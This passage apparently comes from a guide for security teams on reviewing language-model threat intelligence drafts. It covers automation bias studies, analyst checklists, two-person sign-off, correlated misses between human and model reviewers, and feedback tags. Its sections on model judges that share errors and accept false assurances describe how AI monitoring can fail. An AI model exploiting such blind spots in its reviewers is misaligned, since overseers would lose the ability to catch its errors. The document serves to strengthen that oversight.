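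When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the three delaying designs, they followed it 48 per cent of the time and were right 27 per cent of the time. People with no AI were right on 49 per cent of the same questions, so the delays recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting.

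Deciding first is also slow. If analysts had to extract every indicator themselves before seeing the model's list, the model would save them no time. For an attribution, a quicker method is for the reviewer to read the cited passage and write down the strongest claim it supports before opening the model's claim.

#### Tests with language models

Language models write fluent explanations for almost anything, so older results may not carry over. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer factual questions with ChatGPT. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and people accepted it nine times. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. People who checked sources still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong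 answer four times.

That study was too small to prove much, and Kim and colleagues followed it with a large controlled experiment. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources, and visible inconsistencies in the explanation, made them rely less on wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues' own experiment used difficult science and mathematics problems that participants could not solve themselves. Each of five groups had 25 people, who judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The published rates imply roughly the following:

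| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Full working-out | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the working-out | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that one-sided explanations and showing the AI's working increase misplaced trust. The table only partly supports this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by five percentage points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by 14. Arguments on both sides were the only explanation that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 53 and 47 per cent is about six judgements.

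Two experiments from November 2026 are more encouraging. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people checked facts with AI help. Those who saw explanations that extracted the relevant evidence and showed how it affected the verdict did not accept more wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. Earlier fact-checking studies had found that general summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, a small gain of two to four percentage points, without measurably reducing people's willingness to override wrong advice.

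Overall, the experiments support explanations that give the reviewer checkable evidence much more than they support persuasive prose. None of them used professional threat analysts, but the 25 security operations staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) regarded over-reliance on language models as a central concern. Analysts also have little time to read. According to research cited in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), generic explanation techniques often fail them under pressure, when they need something short that they can act on.

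### Competing hypotheses and checklists filled in by habit

Long before language models existed, intelligence agencies developed structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for testing one's own reasoning. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer devised at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, notes which evidence fits or contradicts each one, and reports the best-supported explanation along with any others the evidence could not rule out. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help the analyst choose between them, even if it looks impressive by itself.

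Threat intelligence teams use such techniques. At TrendAI, for example, analysts must build and test the strongest alternative to their preferred attribution. The threat intelligence team at the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, takes into account evidence that analysts would expect to see but do not, according to CIS's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*. Its analysts also practise devil's advocacy by assuming that their assessment turned out to be wrong and explaining how that could have happened.

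These accounts show that practitioners value the techniques, but neither TrendAI nor Zeltser, who also recommends competing hypotheses, reports testing whether the method makes attributions more accurate. The for-and-against condition in Palod and colleagues' experiment gives the method some indirect support. Bansal and colleagues also found, in a pilot, that highlighting the evidence for two answers misled people less than highlighting the evidence for one. But in both cases the system supplied the alternative. An analyst who has to think of an alternative may do it badly, and a model asked for alternatives may offer weak ones that are easy to dismiss.

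Any of these procedures can become routine, and a reviewer who has written "no contradicting evidence" forty times this month may write it again without looking. A checklist can also make review less accurate, as it did in an experiment by Liu and Gao, though the reviewers were models. They gave a model 30 pairs of program functions, with one vulnerable and one repaired function in each pair. The model judged 10 pairs correctly with no extra help and 11 with a list of facts about the code. When the same facts were presented as a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly. After completing the checklist, the model classified more of the functions as safe.

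People may not behave the same way, and the test covered only 30 pairs. But the mechanism is plausible for people too, since filling in a form can make reviewers feel that they have finished the review. That is a reason to keep the checklist short and to let reviewers record problems that no question covers.

Letting the model fill in the form also seems unwise. In Liu and Gao's main experiments, models readily accepted false assurances that code contained a safety check, which cut their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. They were much more likely to dispute false alarms. A box pre-filled with "alternatives considered, none plausible" is the same kind of assurance. A team that wants a model's help could have it check each claim in a separate step. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but a second model gained less, and its gain could have been chance.

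### Running the checklist on claim (b)

In claim (b) of the invented case, the model turned the vendor's "overlaps with Actor A" into "Actor A did this". Suppose the vendor explains in the same passage that it saw an overlap because the attackers used a remote-access tool that anyone can buy and sent phishing messages that resembled A's. The victims were hospitals, whereas A is known for attacking banks. The reviewer reads this passage and writes "Some similarity to A" before opening the model's claim.

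| Question | Answer for claim (b) |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim about? | Which group carried out the intrusions; no sponsor |
| What did someone observe? | The vendor saw the tool, the messages and the victims; the team saw none of them |
| What did someone infer? | The vendor inferred an overlap; the model inferred that A was responsible |
| Which source supports each step? | The vendor's sentence supports the overlap; nothing supports the second step |
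| Are the sources independent? | There is only one |
| What else would explain the evidence? | Another buyer of the tool, or someone imitating A |
| Which evidence contradicts the claim? | The choice of hospitals, though only weakly |
| What would refute the claim? | Proof that another group controlled the tool's server at the time; nobody has looked |
| Does the confidence wording fit? | No |

The fourth answer is enough to reject the claim as written. To decide what to do next, the reviewer can set the evidence against the three explanations:

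| Evidence | Actor A | Another buyer of the tool | An imitator of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that anyone can buy | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Messages that resemble A's | Fits | Fits only by coincidence | Fits |
| Hospitals as victims | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |

The tool fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them, although a model could easily present it as the main evidence. The messages and the victims support different explanations. An imitator would probably have chosen banks, but attackers sometimes change targets, so the evidence doesn't rule anyone out.

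The reviewer restores the vendor's "overlaps with", adds that the evidence does not show who was responsible, and asks a colleague to find out who controlled the server. *Attribution Worked Example* handles a similar case the same way. Several groups use the same delivery method, so the analyst calls the activity consistent with known methods, leaves the attribution open, and recommends that defenders search for the behaviour. The hospitals can search for the behaviour without knowing who A is.

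## Two-analyst sign-off and what the second review adds

The reviewer of claim (b) has replaced "Actor A did this" with "overlaps with Actor A". A second analyst also has to approve the claim because it concerns attribution. How much the second review adds depends heavily on what that analyst knows before starting.

### Open, blind and fresh reviews

In an open review, the first analyst checks the model's draft, fills in the checklist and signs. The second analyst then reads the draft and the first analyst's answers, and signs or objects. This is quick because the second analyst can go straight to the weakest answers. The second analyst also learns which verdict the first expects.

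In a blind review, the software hides each analyst's verdict from the other until both have submitted one. Both analysts get the draft and its lineage record, and they can work at the same time. Neither can copy the other's verdict, but both have read the model's claim and may have been persuaded by it.

In a fresh review, the second analyst reaches a conclusion before seeing the model's answer. For claim (b), the analyst would get the vendor's report, the incident record and an open question, such as "What does this evidence show about who carried out the intrusions?" The analyst writes an answer, with a confidence level and the passages it depends on, and then opens the draft. An analyst who has just written "some similarity to A" is unlikely to overlook the draft's stronger claim that "Actor A did this".

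Fresh reviews take the most time and can leave gaps. If a draft names one actor and 30 techniques, and the second analyst considers only the actor, the techniques don't get a second check. It probably makes sense to use open reviews for doubtful campaign links inside the team, blind reviews for internal attributions, and fresh reviews only for accusations the team plans to publish.

### When the two analysts disagree

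If the analysts disagree, they can discuss the claim, which works well if one of them overlooked a passage but less well if a junior analyst gives way to a senior one. Alternatively, a third analyst can adjudicate by reading the evidence and both sets of reasons, ideally without knowing who wrote which. The adjudicator can release the claim, weaken it, or hold it until more evidence arrives.

Breast screening in England has long used two readers to examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at 46 centres, of which 13 sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 to a group. Some centres also arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted a recall. Security teams could similarly send the adjudicator a few claims that both analysts approved, because an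 adjudicator who sees only disagreements will never see an error that both analysts missed.

Either analyst should be able to block release. If a manager with a deadline can quietly publish over an objection, the second sign-off is no safeguard. A manager might overrule a block in an emergency, but only under their own name and with a written reason. The analyst who objects also needs to give a reason and a date for reviewing the claim again, or blocked claims will pile up. Meanwhile, the team can release whatever the analysts agree on, such as the overlap with A.

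The audit record should contain the exact version of the claim and, for each analyst, their name, original verdict and reasons, the time, and what they had seen before deciding. Later changes should go in as new entries. If the software overwrites the original verdicts with the agreed verdict, the team can no longer tell whether the analysts agreed independently or one deferred to the other.

### The EU's two-person rule

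The EU's AI Act requires a two-person check for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

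An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirement for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

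The rule does not cover naming hackers from their malware and servers, so for threat intelligence it is at most a model. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The article's word "separately" suggests two distinct checks, but the article does not explicitly require the second person to decide without knowing the first's verdict.

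### How many errors get past two analysts

Let *m* be the probability that an analyst misses a wrong output, and assume it is the same for both analysts. For each wrong output, score an analyst 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. These scores have an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). If *P* is the probability that both analysts miss, the correlation between their misses is

*r* = (*P* − *m*²) / *m*(1 − *m*)

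and rearranging gives

*P* = *m*² + *r*·*m*(1 − *m*)

If either analyst can block release, *P* is the share of wrong outputs that get through. Take 20 wrong attributions and a miss rate of 0.3. One analyst would let six through on average. With two analysts, the result depends on *r*:

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both miss | Wrong attributions left | Share of the first analyst's misses that the second catches |
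|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 3.9 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 6 | 0% |

The second analyst has the same skill in all three rows. When the correlation between the two analysts' misses is 0.5, the second review removes half as many errors as it would if the misses were unrelated, and at a correlation of 1 it removes none.

A second review can let more errors through if the team makes time for it by shortening the first. If haste raises each analyst's miss rate to 0.5 and *r* is 0.5, then *P* is 0.375 and 7.5 of the 20 errors get through, compared with six for one unhurried analyst.

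### Why two analysts miss the same errors

Some correlation is unavoidable because some errors are harder to spot than others. For example, ten of the 20 wrong attributions might be easy to spot, with each analyst missing 10 per cent of them, while the other ten are hard, with each analyst missing half. The average miss rate is still 0.3. If the analysts work separately, they will both miss an average of 0.1 easy errors and 2.5 hard ones. That leaves 2.6 errors, instead of the 1.8 expected if all errors were equally hard to spot, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19.

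The rest comes from what the analysts share, such as a draft that can lead both of them to the same wrong answer. This may have happened with the domain labels in the study by Froudakis and colleagues. Having the second analyst work without seeing the draft removes that cause but leaves the others.

If both analysts read only the vendor's report, neither will learn who else rents space on the server in claim (c). Early reports on the MOVEit attacks could have misled careful readers in the same way, however many reviewed them. The second analyst may therefore add more by checking a different source, such as hosting records, than by rereading the report.

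Colleagues also tend to have the same training. They may have learned from the same alias list that two names refer to the same group, or may both expect a certain country to be behind attacks on banks. An analyst from another team might help, as on Unit 42's review board. A shared deadline is easier to fix. Two analysts with ten minutes each will probably both skip the slowest check, so the team could assign it to one of them.

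### What the second review costs

A second reviewer can also block correct outputs. Suppose the team has 80 correct attributions, and each analyst wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them. One analyst blocks four. If two analysts err independently and either can block an attribution, they block 7.8 on average. An adjudicator may reverse some of these rejections, but that takes a third person's time.

Waiting for the second analyst can delay a report more than the review itself. If the first analyst signs off on Friday evening and the second is back on Monday, a half-hour review holds up the report for a weekend. Publishing the indicators under a provisional name, as Mandiant did with UNC2452, lets defenders act before the attribution is settled.

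Two signatures can also diffuse responsibility. The first analyst may take less care because somebody else will check the work, and the second may assume that the first did it properly.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Teams that keep both original verdicts can measure how often their analysts agree. Suppose two analysts review 100 outputs:

| | Second analyst accepts | Second analyst rejects |
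|---|---|---|
| First analyst accepts | 80 | 6 |
| First analyst rejects | 6 | 8 |

The two analysts agree on 88 outputs, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because each accepts 86 per cent of outputs. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.86 × 0.86, or 74.0 per cent, of outputs, and both would reject 0.14 × 0.14, or 2.0 per cent. The agreement expected by chance is therefore about 75.9 per cent.

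Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the analysts achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759), or about 0.50, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Liu and Gao report a very similar case, in which two language models labelled another model's answers by whether it had checked the notes it received. The two agreed 85 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.52.

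Kappa does not show who is right, since two analysts who make the same mistakes will have a high kappa. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 sets of mammograms from a Scottish screening service. Kappa for pairs of readers averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Pairs with higher agreement did not find significantly more cancers, but they sent fewer cases to the arbiter. Agreement was also higher when the first reader was more experienced than the second. The second reader could look at the first reader's opinion, so less experienced readers may have been following their seniors.

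A low kappa suggests that the analysts interpret the rules differently. A sudden rise in kappa is also worth investigating, especially if the team has just moved from blind to open reviews.

### Medication checks

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, and some of the best evidence on them comes from a randomised trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines in simulations with planted errors. Nurses working in pairs each had to check the drug, dose and other details separately. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7 per cent.

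If the misses had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 89 per cent of the errors by the formula. The actual result implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses. That figure also reflects any loss of effort, because nurses who try less hard in pairs each miss more errors.

Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0 per cent of errors alone and 67.0 per cent in pairs, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their detection rate was 26 per cent higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2 per cent alone to 82.5 per cent in pairs. Paired checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

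The trial tested double checks that nurses carried out as intended, but in ordinary hospital work nurses often don't do them that way. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on the practice, includes an Australian children's hospital whose policy required independent checks. Of 3,563 doses that needed an independent check, 1.0 per cent received one. Another 92.5 per cent received a primed check, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect, much as in an open review. The reasons the review gives for skipped checks include interruptions, heavy workloads, having no colleague nearby, and junior nurses' reluctance to challenge senior ones.

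*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports observations of nurses who satisfied a two-signature rule with checks that were "performative at best". Some nurses saw no point in rechecking a dose that had been right three shifts in a row. An analyst who approved the same alias last week may also see no point in checking it again.

The evidence on actual medication errors is mixed:

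- *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Only one of those three found significantly fewer errors with double checking.
- An older comparison, which *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* summarises, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks.
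- Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, studied a unit that stopped requiring the checks for most medicines. Rates of error and harm did not differ.
- In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable at the double check, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses went over the wrong step together and did not recognise it as wrong.

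ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* argues for keeping double checks but using them selectively. It cites studies in which second checks detected between 58 and 95 per cent of errors.

These results carry over best to indicators. An analyst compares a hash with its source much as a nurse compares a label with a chart, and both checks have a definite right answer. Attribution involves more interpretation, so the detection rates may not apply to it. The problems of effort and seniority seem likely to arise in any team that needs two signatures.

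### Double reading in radiology

Reading mammograms is closer to attribution, because both require judging ambiguous evidence. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that adding a blinded second reader in a Dutch programme raised the number of cancers detected from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings, and the number of women called back from 30 to 36 per 1,000.

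Cooper and colleagues used records of 1.12 million women to test whether seeing the first reader's decision affects the second reader's. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second did the same 74.7 per cent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 per cent if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recall her, visibility made no difference.

Second readers copied first readers' decisions to recall women, but not their decisions against recall. This pattern would be safer for a security team than the reverse, because copied objections delay a report, while copied approvals let mistakes through. But about 95 per cent of women are not recalled at a first reading, so the second reader learns little from that decision, whereas a senior colleague's signature under an attribution is probably more persuasive.

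Hiding the first reader's decision from the second had only a modest effect on outcomes. After arbitration, centres with blinded second readers recalled 3.96 per cent of women and the others recalled 4.16 per cent, while cancer detection was about the same. Part of the gap reflects other differences between the centres, which chose their own method, since even the first readers recalled fewer women at blinded centres. Blinding may matter more where nobody arbitrates. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of such a programme, in which blinded double reading found 83 per cent of cancers and unblinded double reading found 76 per cent.

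#### AI as one of the readers

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with a Google system, using past mammograms from 45,602 women. Pairs of human readers arbitrated under each centre's usual rules. One human reader plus AI found 49.2 per cent of the cancers that came to light within 39 months, while two human readers found 48.0 per cent. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers that nobody could confirm until years later. The AI arm was no worse on false alarms and halved the number of initial human readings, but it needed 53 per cent more arbitrations.

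Arbitration removed much of the AI's potential benefit. Human arbiters overruled the AI's warnings for 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only after that screening round. The arbiters sometimes had good reason to be sceptical, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known. A second reviewer's correct warning helps only if the adjudicator accepts it, which is hard to do when the evidence for it is poor.

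A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, also found that replacing one reader with AI saved about 32 per cent of the total time. But a human with AI missed 40 cancers that two humans had caught, and 35 of these were high risk.

Trials in working clinics have been encouraging. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist working with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. It also covers MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically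 significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

This is good evidence that software can be a useful second reader, but the conditions were favourable. The AI read the mammogram itself, as in a fresh review, rather than judging another AI's draft. Its developers could also test it against biopsies and years of follow-up. Attributions are rarely confirmed that well, so a security team may never find out which of its two reviewers was right.

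### Double data extraction in research

Systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, also have two people extract the data. *Single Data Extraction Generated More Errors Than Double Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (Buscemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a pilot comparison of two methods. In the first, two people extracted the data independently and then settled their differences, while in the second, one person extracted the data and another verified them. The second method produced about 22 per cent more errors but took about 36 per cent less time, and the two methods mostly gave similar estimates of treatment effects.

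Of the three fields, this one has the task most similar to extracting indicators and techniques from a long report. The study suggests that a second, independent extraction finds more errors than reviewing a finished list. But it was small and looked at people checking other people's work, and an analyst may read a model's list differently from a colleague's.

### A second model in place of the second analyst

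A model is cheaper than a second analyst and works at weekends. It might also make different mistakes from a human colleague, which would be valuable. For reviewers with different miss rates, the formula becomes

*P* = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose the first analyst again misses 30 per cent of 20 wrong attributions. If the second reviewer is a model that misses 40 per cent, and its misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the analyst's, about 3.3 errors would remain. A second human analyst who misses only 30 per cent would leave more errors, about 3.9, if their misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first analyst's.

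Because a model wrote the draft, a similar model reviewing it may well repeat the same errors. If the second model misses 70 per cent of them, about five of the 20 errors remain, only one fewer than with a single analyst.

These miss rates are invented, but research on other tasks supports the concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, so upgrading both models might make them less independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge on grading tasks and found that they tended to be wrong on the same cases, even when they came from different vendors.

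Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, which here gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. A unanimous vote by ten models is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent votes would be.

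A second model may also accept the first analyst's judgement too readily, as models accepted false assurances about program code in Liu and Gao's experiments. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. These rates may not apply to an analyst's sign-off.

When asked in a separate step to check each claim against the code, the model refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and only 2 per cent of the true ones. It was much less reliable with warnings, wrongly refuting 45 per cent of the true ones. A security team could therefore use a model to challenge what the first analyst approved, but should not use it to dismiss an analyst's objection.

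Telling the model to be sceptical is probably not enough. When Liu and Gao presented each assurance as a claim to verify, accuracy on false assurances rose from 64 to 82 per cent. On new code it rose only from 38 to 45 per cent, which could have been chance. The separate checking step did better on new code, though not clearly for every model.

For now, a model is better suited to providing an extra check than the second sign-off. It should preferably come from a different developer than the drafting model, receive the claim and its sources but not the first analyst's verdict, and quote the passage behind each objection. An objection sends the claim to a person, and an approval has no effect. To test whether the extra check is worthwhile, the team can run the model on wrong outputs that the team's analysts previously approved, since those are the errors a second reviewer has to catch.

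## Feedback tags and how they change the system

Feedback tags store analysts' verdicts in a form that software can use, and each tag points to the output's lineage record. A team can use the tags to fix a report the same day or to retrain a model months later. It also needs the stored verdicts to test a second model on errors that its analysts once approved. A wrong tag can introduce errors into the report, the retrained model and the test.

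### Correct, partial and false

Each type of output needs its own definitions, because reviewers will otherwise draw the lines in different places. These are recommendations:

| Output | Correct | Partial | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article triage | Right decision and priority | Right decision, wrong priority | Wrong decision |
| Indicator | Exact string, right type, malicious | Malicious, but with the wrong type, dates or scope | Altered, harmless or absent from the source |
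| Malware or actor name | Right entity and type | Right entity, wrong type | Not in the source, or two groups merged into one |
| ATT&CK technique | The source describes the behaviour and the number fits | Right technique, wrong sub-technique | The source does not describe the behaviour |
| Attribution | The evidence supports this actor at this confidence | Right actor, overstated or understated confidence | The evidence points elsewhere or supports no link |
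| Campaign link | The cited evidence supports the link | True link, wrong evidence | No adequate evidence |

The "partial" tag needs a reason code because it covers problems that need different fixes. If a model lists the malware family PlugX as an actor, it has the right entity but the wrong type, and a programmer can probably fix the step that sorts names into categories. If it names the right actor with too much confidence, the team may need to change the prompt. Reviewers are most likely to overlook a true link supported by the wrong evidence. For example, the malware's configuration may show that an incident belongs to a campaign, but the model cites only a shared IP address. The link is correct, but the same reasoning could produce a false link in another case.

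Giving half a point for each partially correct attribution hides whether the model was too cautious or too confident. Suppose reviewers tag 100 attributions in each of two months, and both times 70 are correct, 20 partial and 10 false. The model scores 80 in both months. But all 20 partial attributions may have been too cautious in the first month and too confident in the second, which is much worse for anyone blamed in them.

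The "false" tag also needs reason codes, at least to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that are only unsupported and may still turn out to be true.

Tags attach to outputs, so reviewers cannot tag an indicator that the model missed. They need a way to add missing indicators themselves, or the team will learn a lot about the model's precision but almost nothing about its recall.

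### Tags for the three claims

The claims from the invented case would get these tags:

| Claim | Tag | Reason code | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The string is the hash of a malicious file | False | Not an indicator | Delete the entry |
| (b) Actor A did this | Partial | Overstated confidence | "Activity overlaps with Actor A" |
| (c) The incident belongs to campaign C | False | Unsupported: shared hosting | Delete the link, keep the address in the incident record |

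Claim (a) looks like the right entity with the wrong type, since the string is in the report. But a commit ID is harmless whatever its label, so correcting the type leaves nothing useful.

Claim (b) is harder to tag. A is the "right actor" only in the sense that the vendor named A. Nobody has shown that A was responsible, so a stricter team could tag the claim false. Either tag works if reviewers apply it consistently and record the same reason code. When the team counts how many outputs were fit to release as written, it should count partial ones as failures.

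The system should learn from the tag on claim (c) that one shared address is not enough to connect the incident to campaign C. The tag does not mean that the two are unrelated.

### Existing formats for feedback

MISP is free software that organisations use to share threat intelligence. Since 2016 its users have been able to report a "sighting" when they see a shared indicator. At first they could only add to the count of sightings, so they had no way to report that an indicator was harmless. MISP Project (2017) therefore added false-positive reports and expiry dates. It also added a field for the source of a sighting, because a false positive in a decoy network can mean something different from one in a provider's main routers.

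Analysts report sightings in MISP by clicking a thumb up or a thumb down, according to *Sightings*, a guide from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. MISP shows the totals beside each indicator. One person can click several times, so five false-positive reports may all come from one analyst. The MISP Project's *MISP 2.4.187 released with analyst data feature* (2024) announced a newer feature that lets analysts rate almost anything in MISP from 0 to 100, including another analyst's note.

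STIX has an Opinion object for judging whether someone else's information is correct. A 2017 drafting note from OASIS, the body that maintains STIX, lists five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", numbered 1 to 5 so that users can calculate statistics. An Opinion can apply to a relationship, so an analyst can reject an attribution without disputing that the actor or the incident exists. In an example from OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), an analyst strongly disagrees with such a link because the group has spent three years attacking Spanish infrastructure and the change of target seems too great. A reviewer might question that reasoning, since attackers do change targets, but can do so only because the analyst filled in the explanation field, which is optional.

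*Feedback* in CTIM, a data model from the technology company Cisco, requires a reason alongside its numerical verdict. *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, the template for security teams that log their overrides of an AI system, has analysts mark each decision as correct or incorrect. If they mark it incorrect, they also record how confident they are in their own correction. Explaining why they agreed with a decision is optional.

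| Format | Verdict | Reason | Equivalent of "partial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP sighting | Seen, false positive or expiry date | No field | None |
| MISP opinion | 0 to 100 | Free text in a note | A middling number |
| STIX Opinion | Five steps | Optional free text | "Neutral" or "disagree", neither exact |
| CTIM Feedback | A whole number | Required free text | Whatever number the team chooses |
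| *AI Decision Review Guidelines* | Yes or no | Free text, preferably with set categories | None |

None of them fully matches the three tags. A middling score such as 50 is particularly ambiguous because it could mean that the claim is half right or that the analyst doesn't know. OASIS leaves the interpretation of Opinions to each sharing community. A team that uses STIX could put its tag and reason code in the object's "labels" field, and give the model its own identity so that the Opinion clearly concerns the model's work.

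### Correcting records, lists and rules

The fastest change is to the record. The reviewer fixes the claim, and the software uses the lineage record to find every report, blocklist and campaign link that depends on it. If the team has already shared the claim, it sends a retraction. This can take minutes, but it doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake again.

Changes to lists and rules take hours or days and prevent some errors from recurring. The security company NVISO describes an automatic version in *Report sightings from Kibana to MISP* (2020). Analysts flag true and false positives while they search their logs, and MISP counts the flags. Other software can remove an indicator once its false-positive reports pass a threshold, or raise its severity if enough people confirm it. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) proposes a scoring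 model that uses the same feedback.

Automatic removal is risky because an address can be harmless in one network and malicious in another. A team that sees a false alarm should usually add the address to its own exception list before asking everyone else to delete it.

*AI Decision Review Guidelines* presents updating the documents that the AI system consults, such as lists of known partners and common harmless alerts, as the main way to teach it. The template treats retraining as a later step that some systems may never need. For claim (a), the team might write a rule that sends any forty-character string after the word "commit" to a person unless a malware database lists it as a file hash. The team can first run the rule on old tagged outputs to see how many real hashes it would also send to a person.

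### Prompt examples and retrieval

Some mistakes take too many forms for a rule to cover. Vendors can hedge an attribution in dozens of ways, for example, and a list of phrases will miss many of them. The team can instead put a few corrected examples in the prompt. One example could show the vendor's wording in claim (b), the model's overstatement and the reviewer's correction. If the team has hundreds of corrections, it can store them in a database and have software retrieve the ones most similar to the passage the model is processing.

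This takes days and is easy to reverse, but its effects are unpredictable. In tests by Mezzi and colleagues, worked examples slightly improved the extraction of vulnerabilities but made the models worse at naming actors. A wrong correction can also do more damage here than in a single report, because the software may retrieve it repeatedly.

### Microsoft's Threat Research Agent

Microsoft's Threat Research Agent produced the drafts described earlier. Chen and colleagues say it captures experts' corrections to those drafts and uses them to improve later outputs by changing the prompts. They say the reviews also produce labelled examples that could help train the models, but they report no results from such training.

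Chen and colleagues write that the agent raised indicator precision by 26 percentage points for every model. Their own table of results shows much smaller gains:

| Model | Indicator precision | Technique precision | Technique recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 points | +2.8 | −1.1 |
| o3-mini | +3.6 | +7.1 | −2.0 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | +1.9 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

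The 26 may be a misplaced decimal point, since GPT-4o gained 2.6 points. The text also overstates two of the gains for techniques. It says o3-mini improved from 0.28 to 0.42, but in the table o3-mini starts at 0.35, and 0.28 is GPT-4o's starting score. It also says the fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 0.31, but that is plain GPT-4o's result, and the fine-tuned model reached 0.25.

Actor profiles improved more, with GPT-4o's average accuracy score rising from 1.5 to 2.7 out of 5. However, GPT-4o also did the grading, and it took nearly four times as long to extract indicators.

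The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from expert feedback. The agent also searches for more material, filters it and checks indicators against VirusTotal, and Chen and colleagues compared the full agent with a model alone. The VirusTotal checks could account for most of the gain in indicator precision. Running the same agent with and without the experts' corrections would measure the effect of the feedback.

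### Test cases and thresholds

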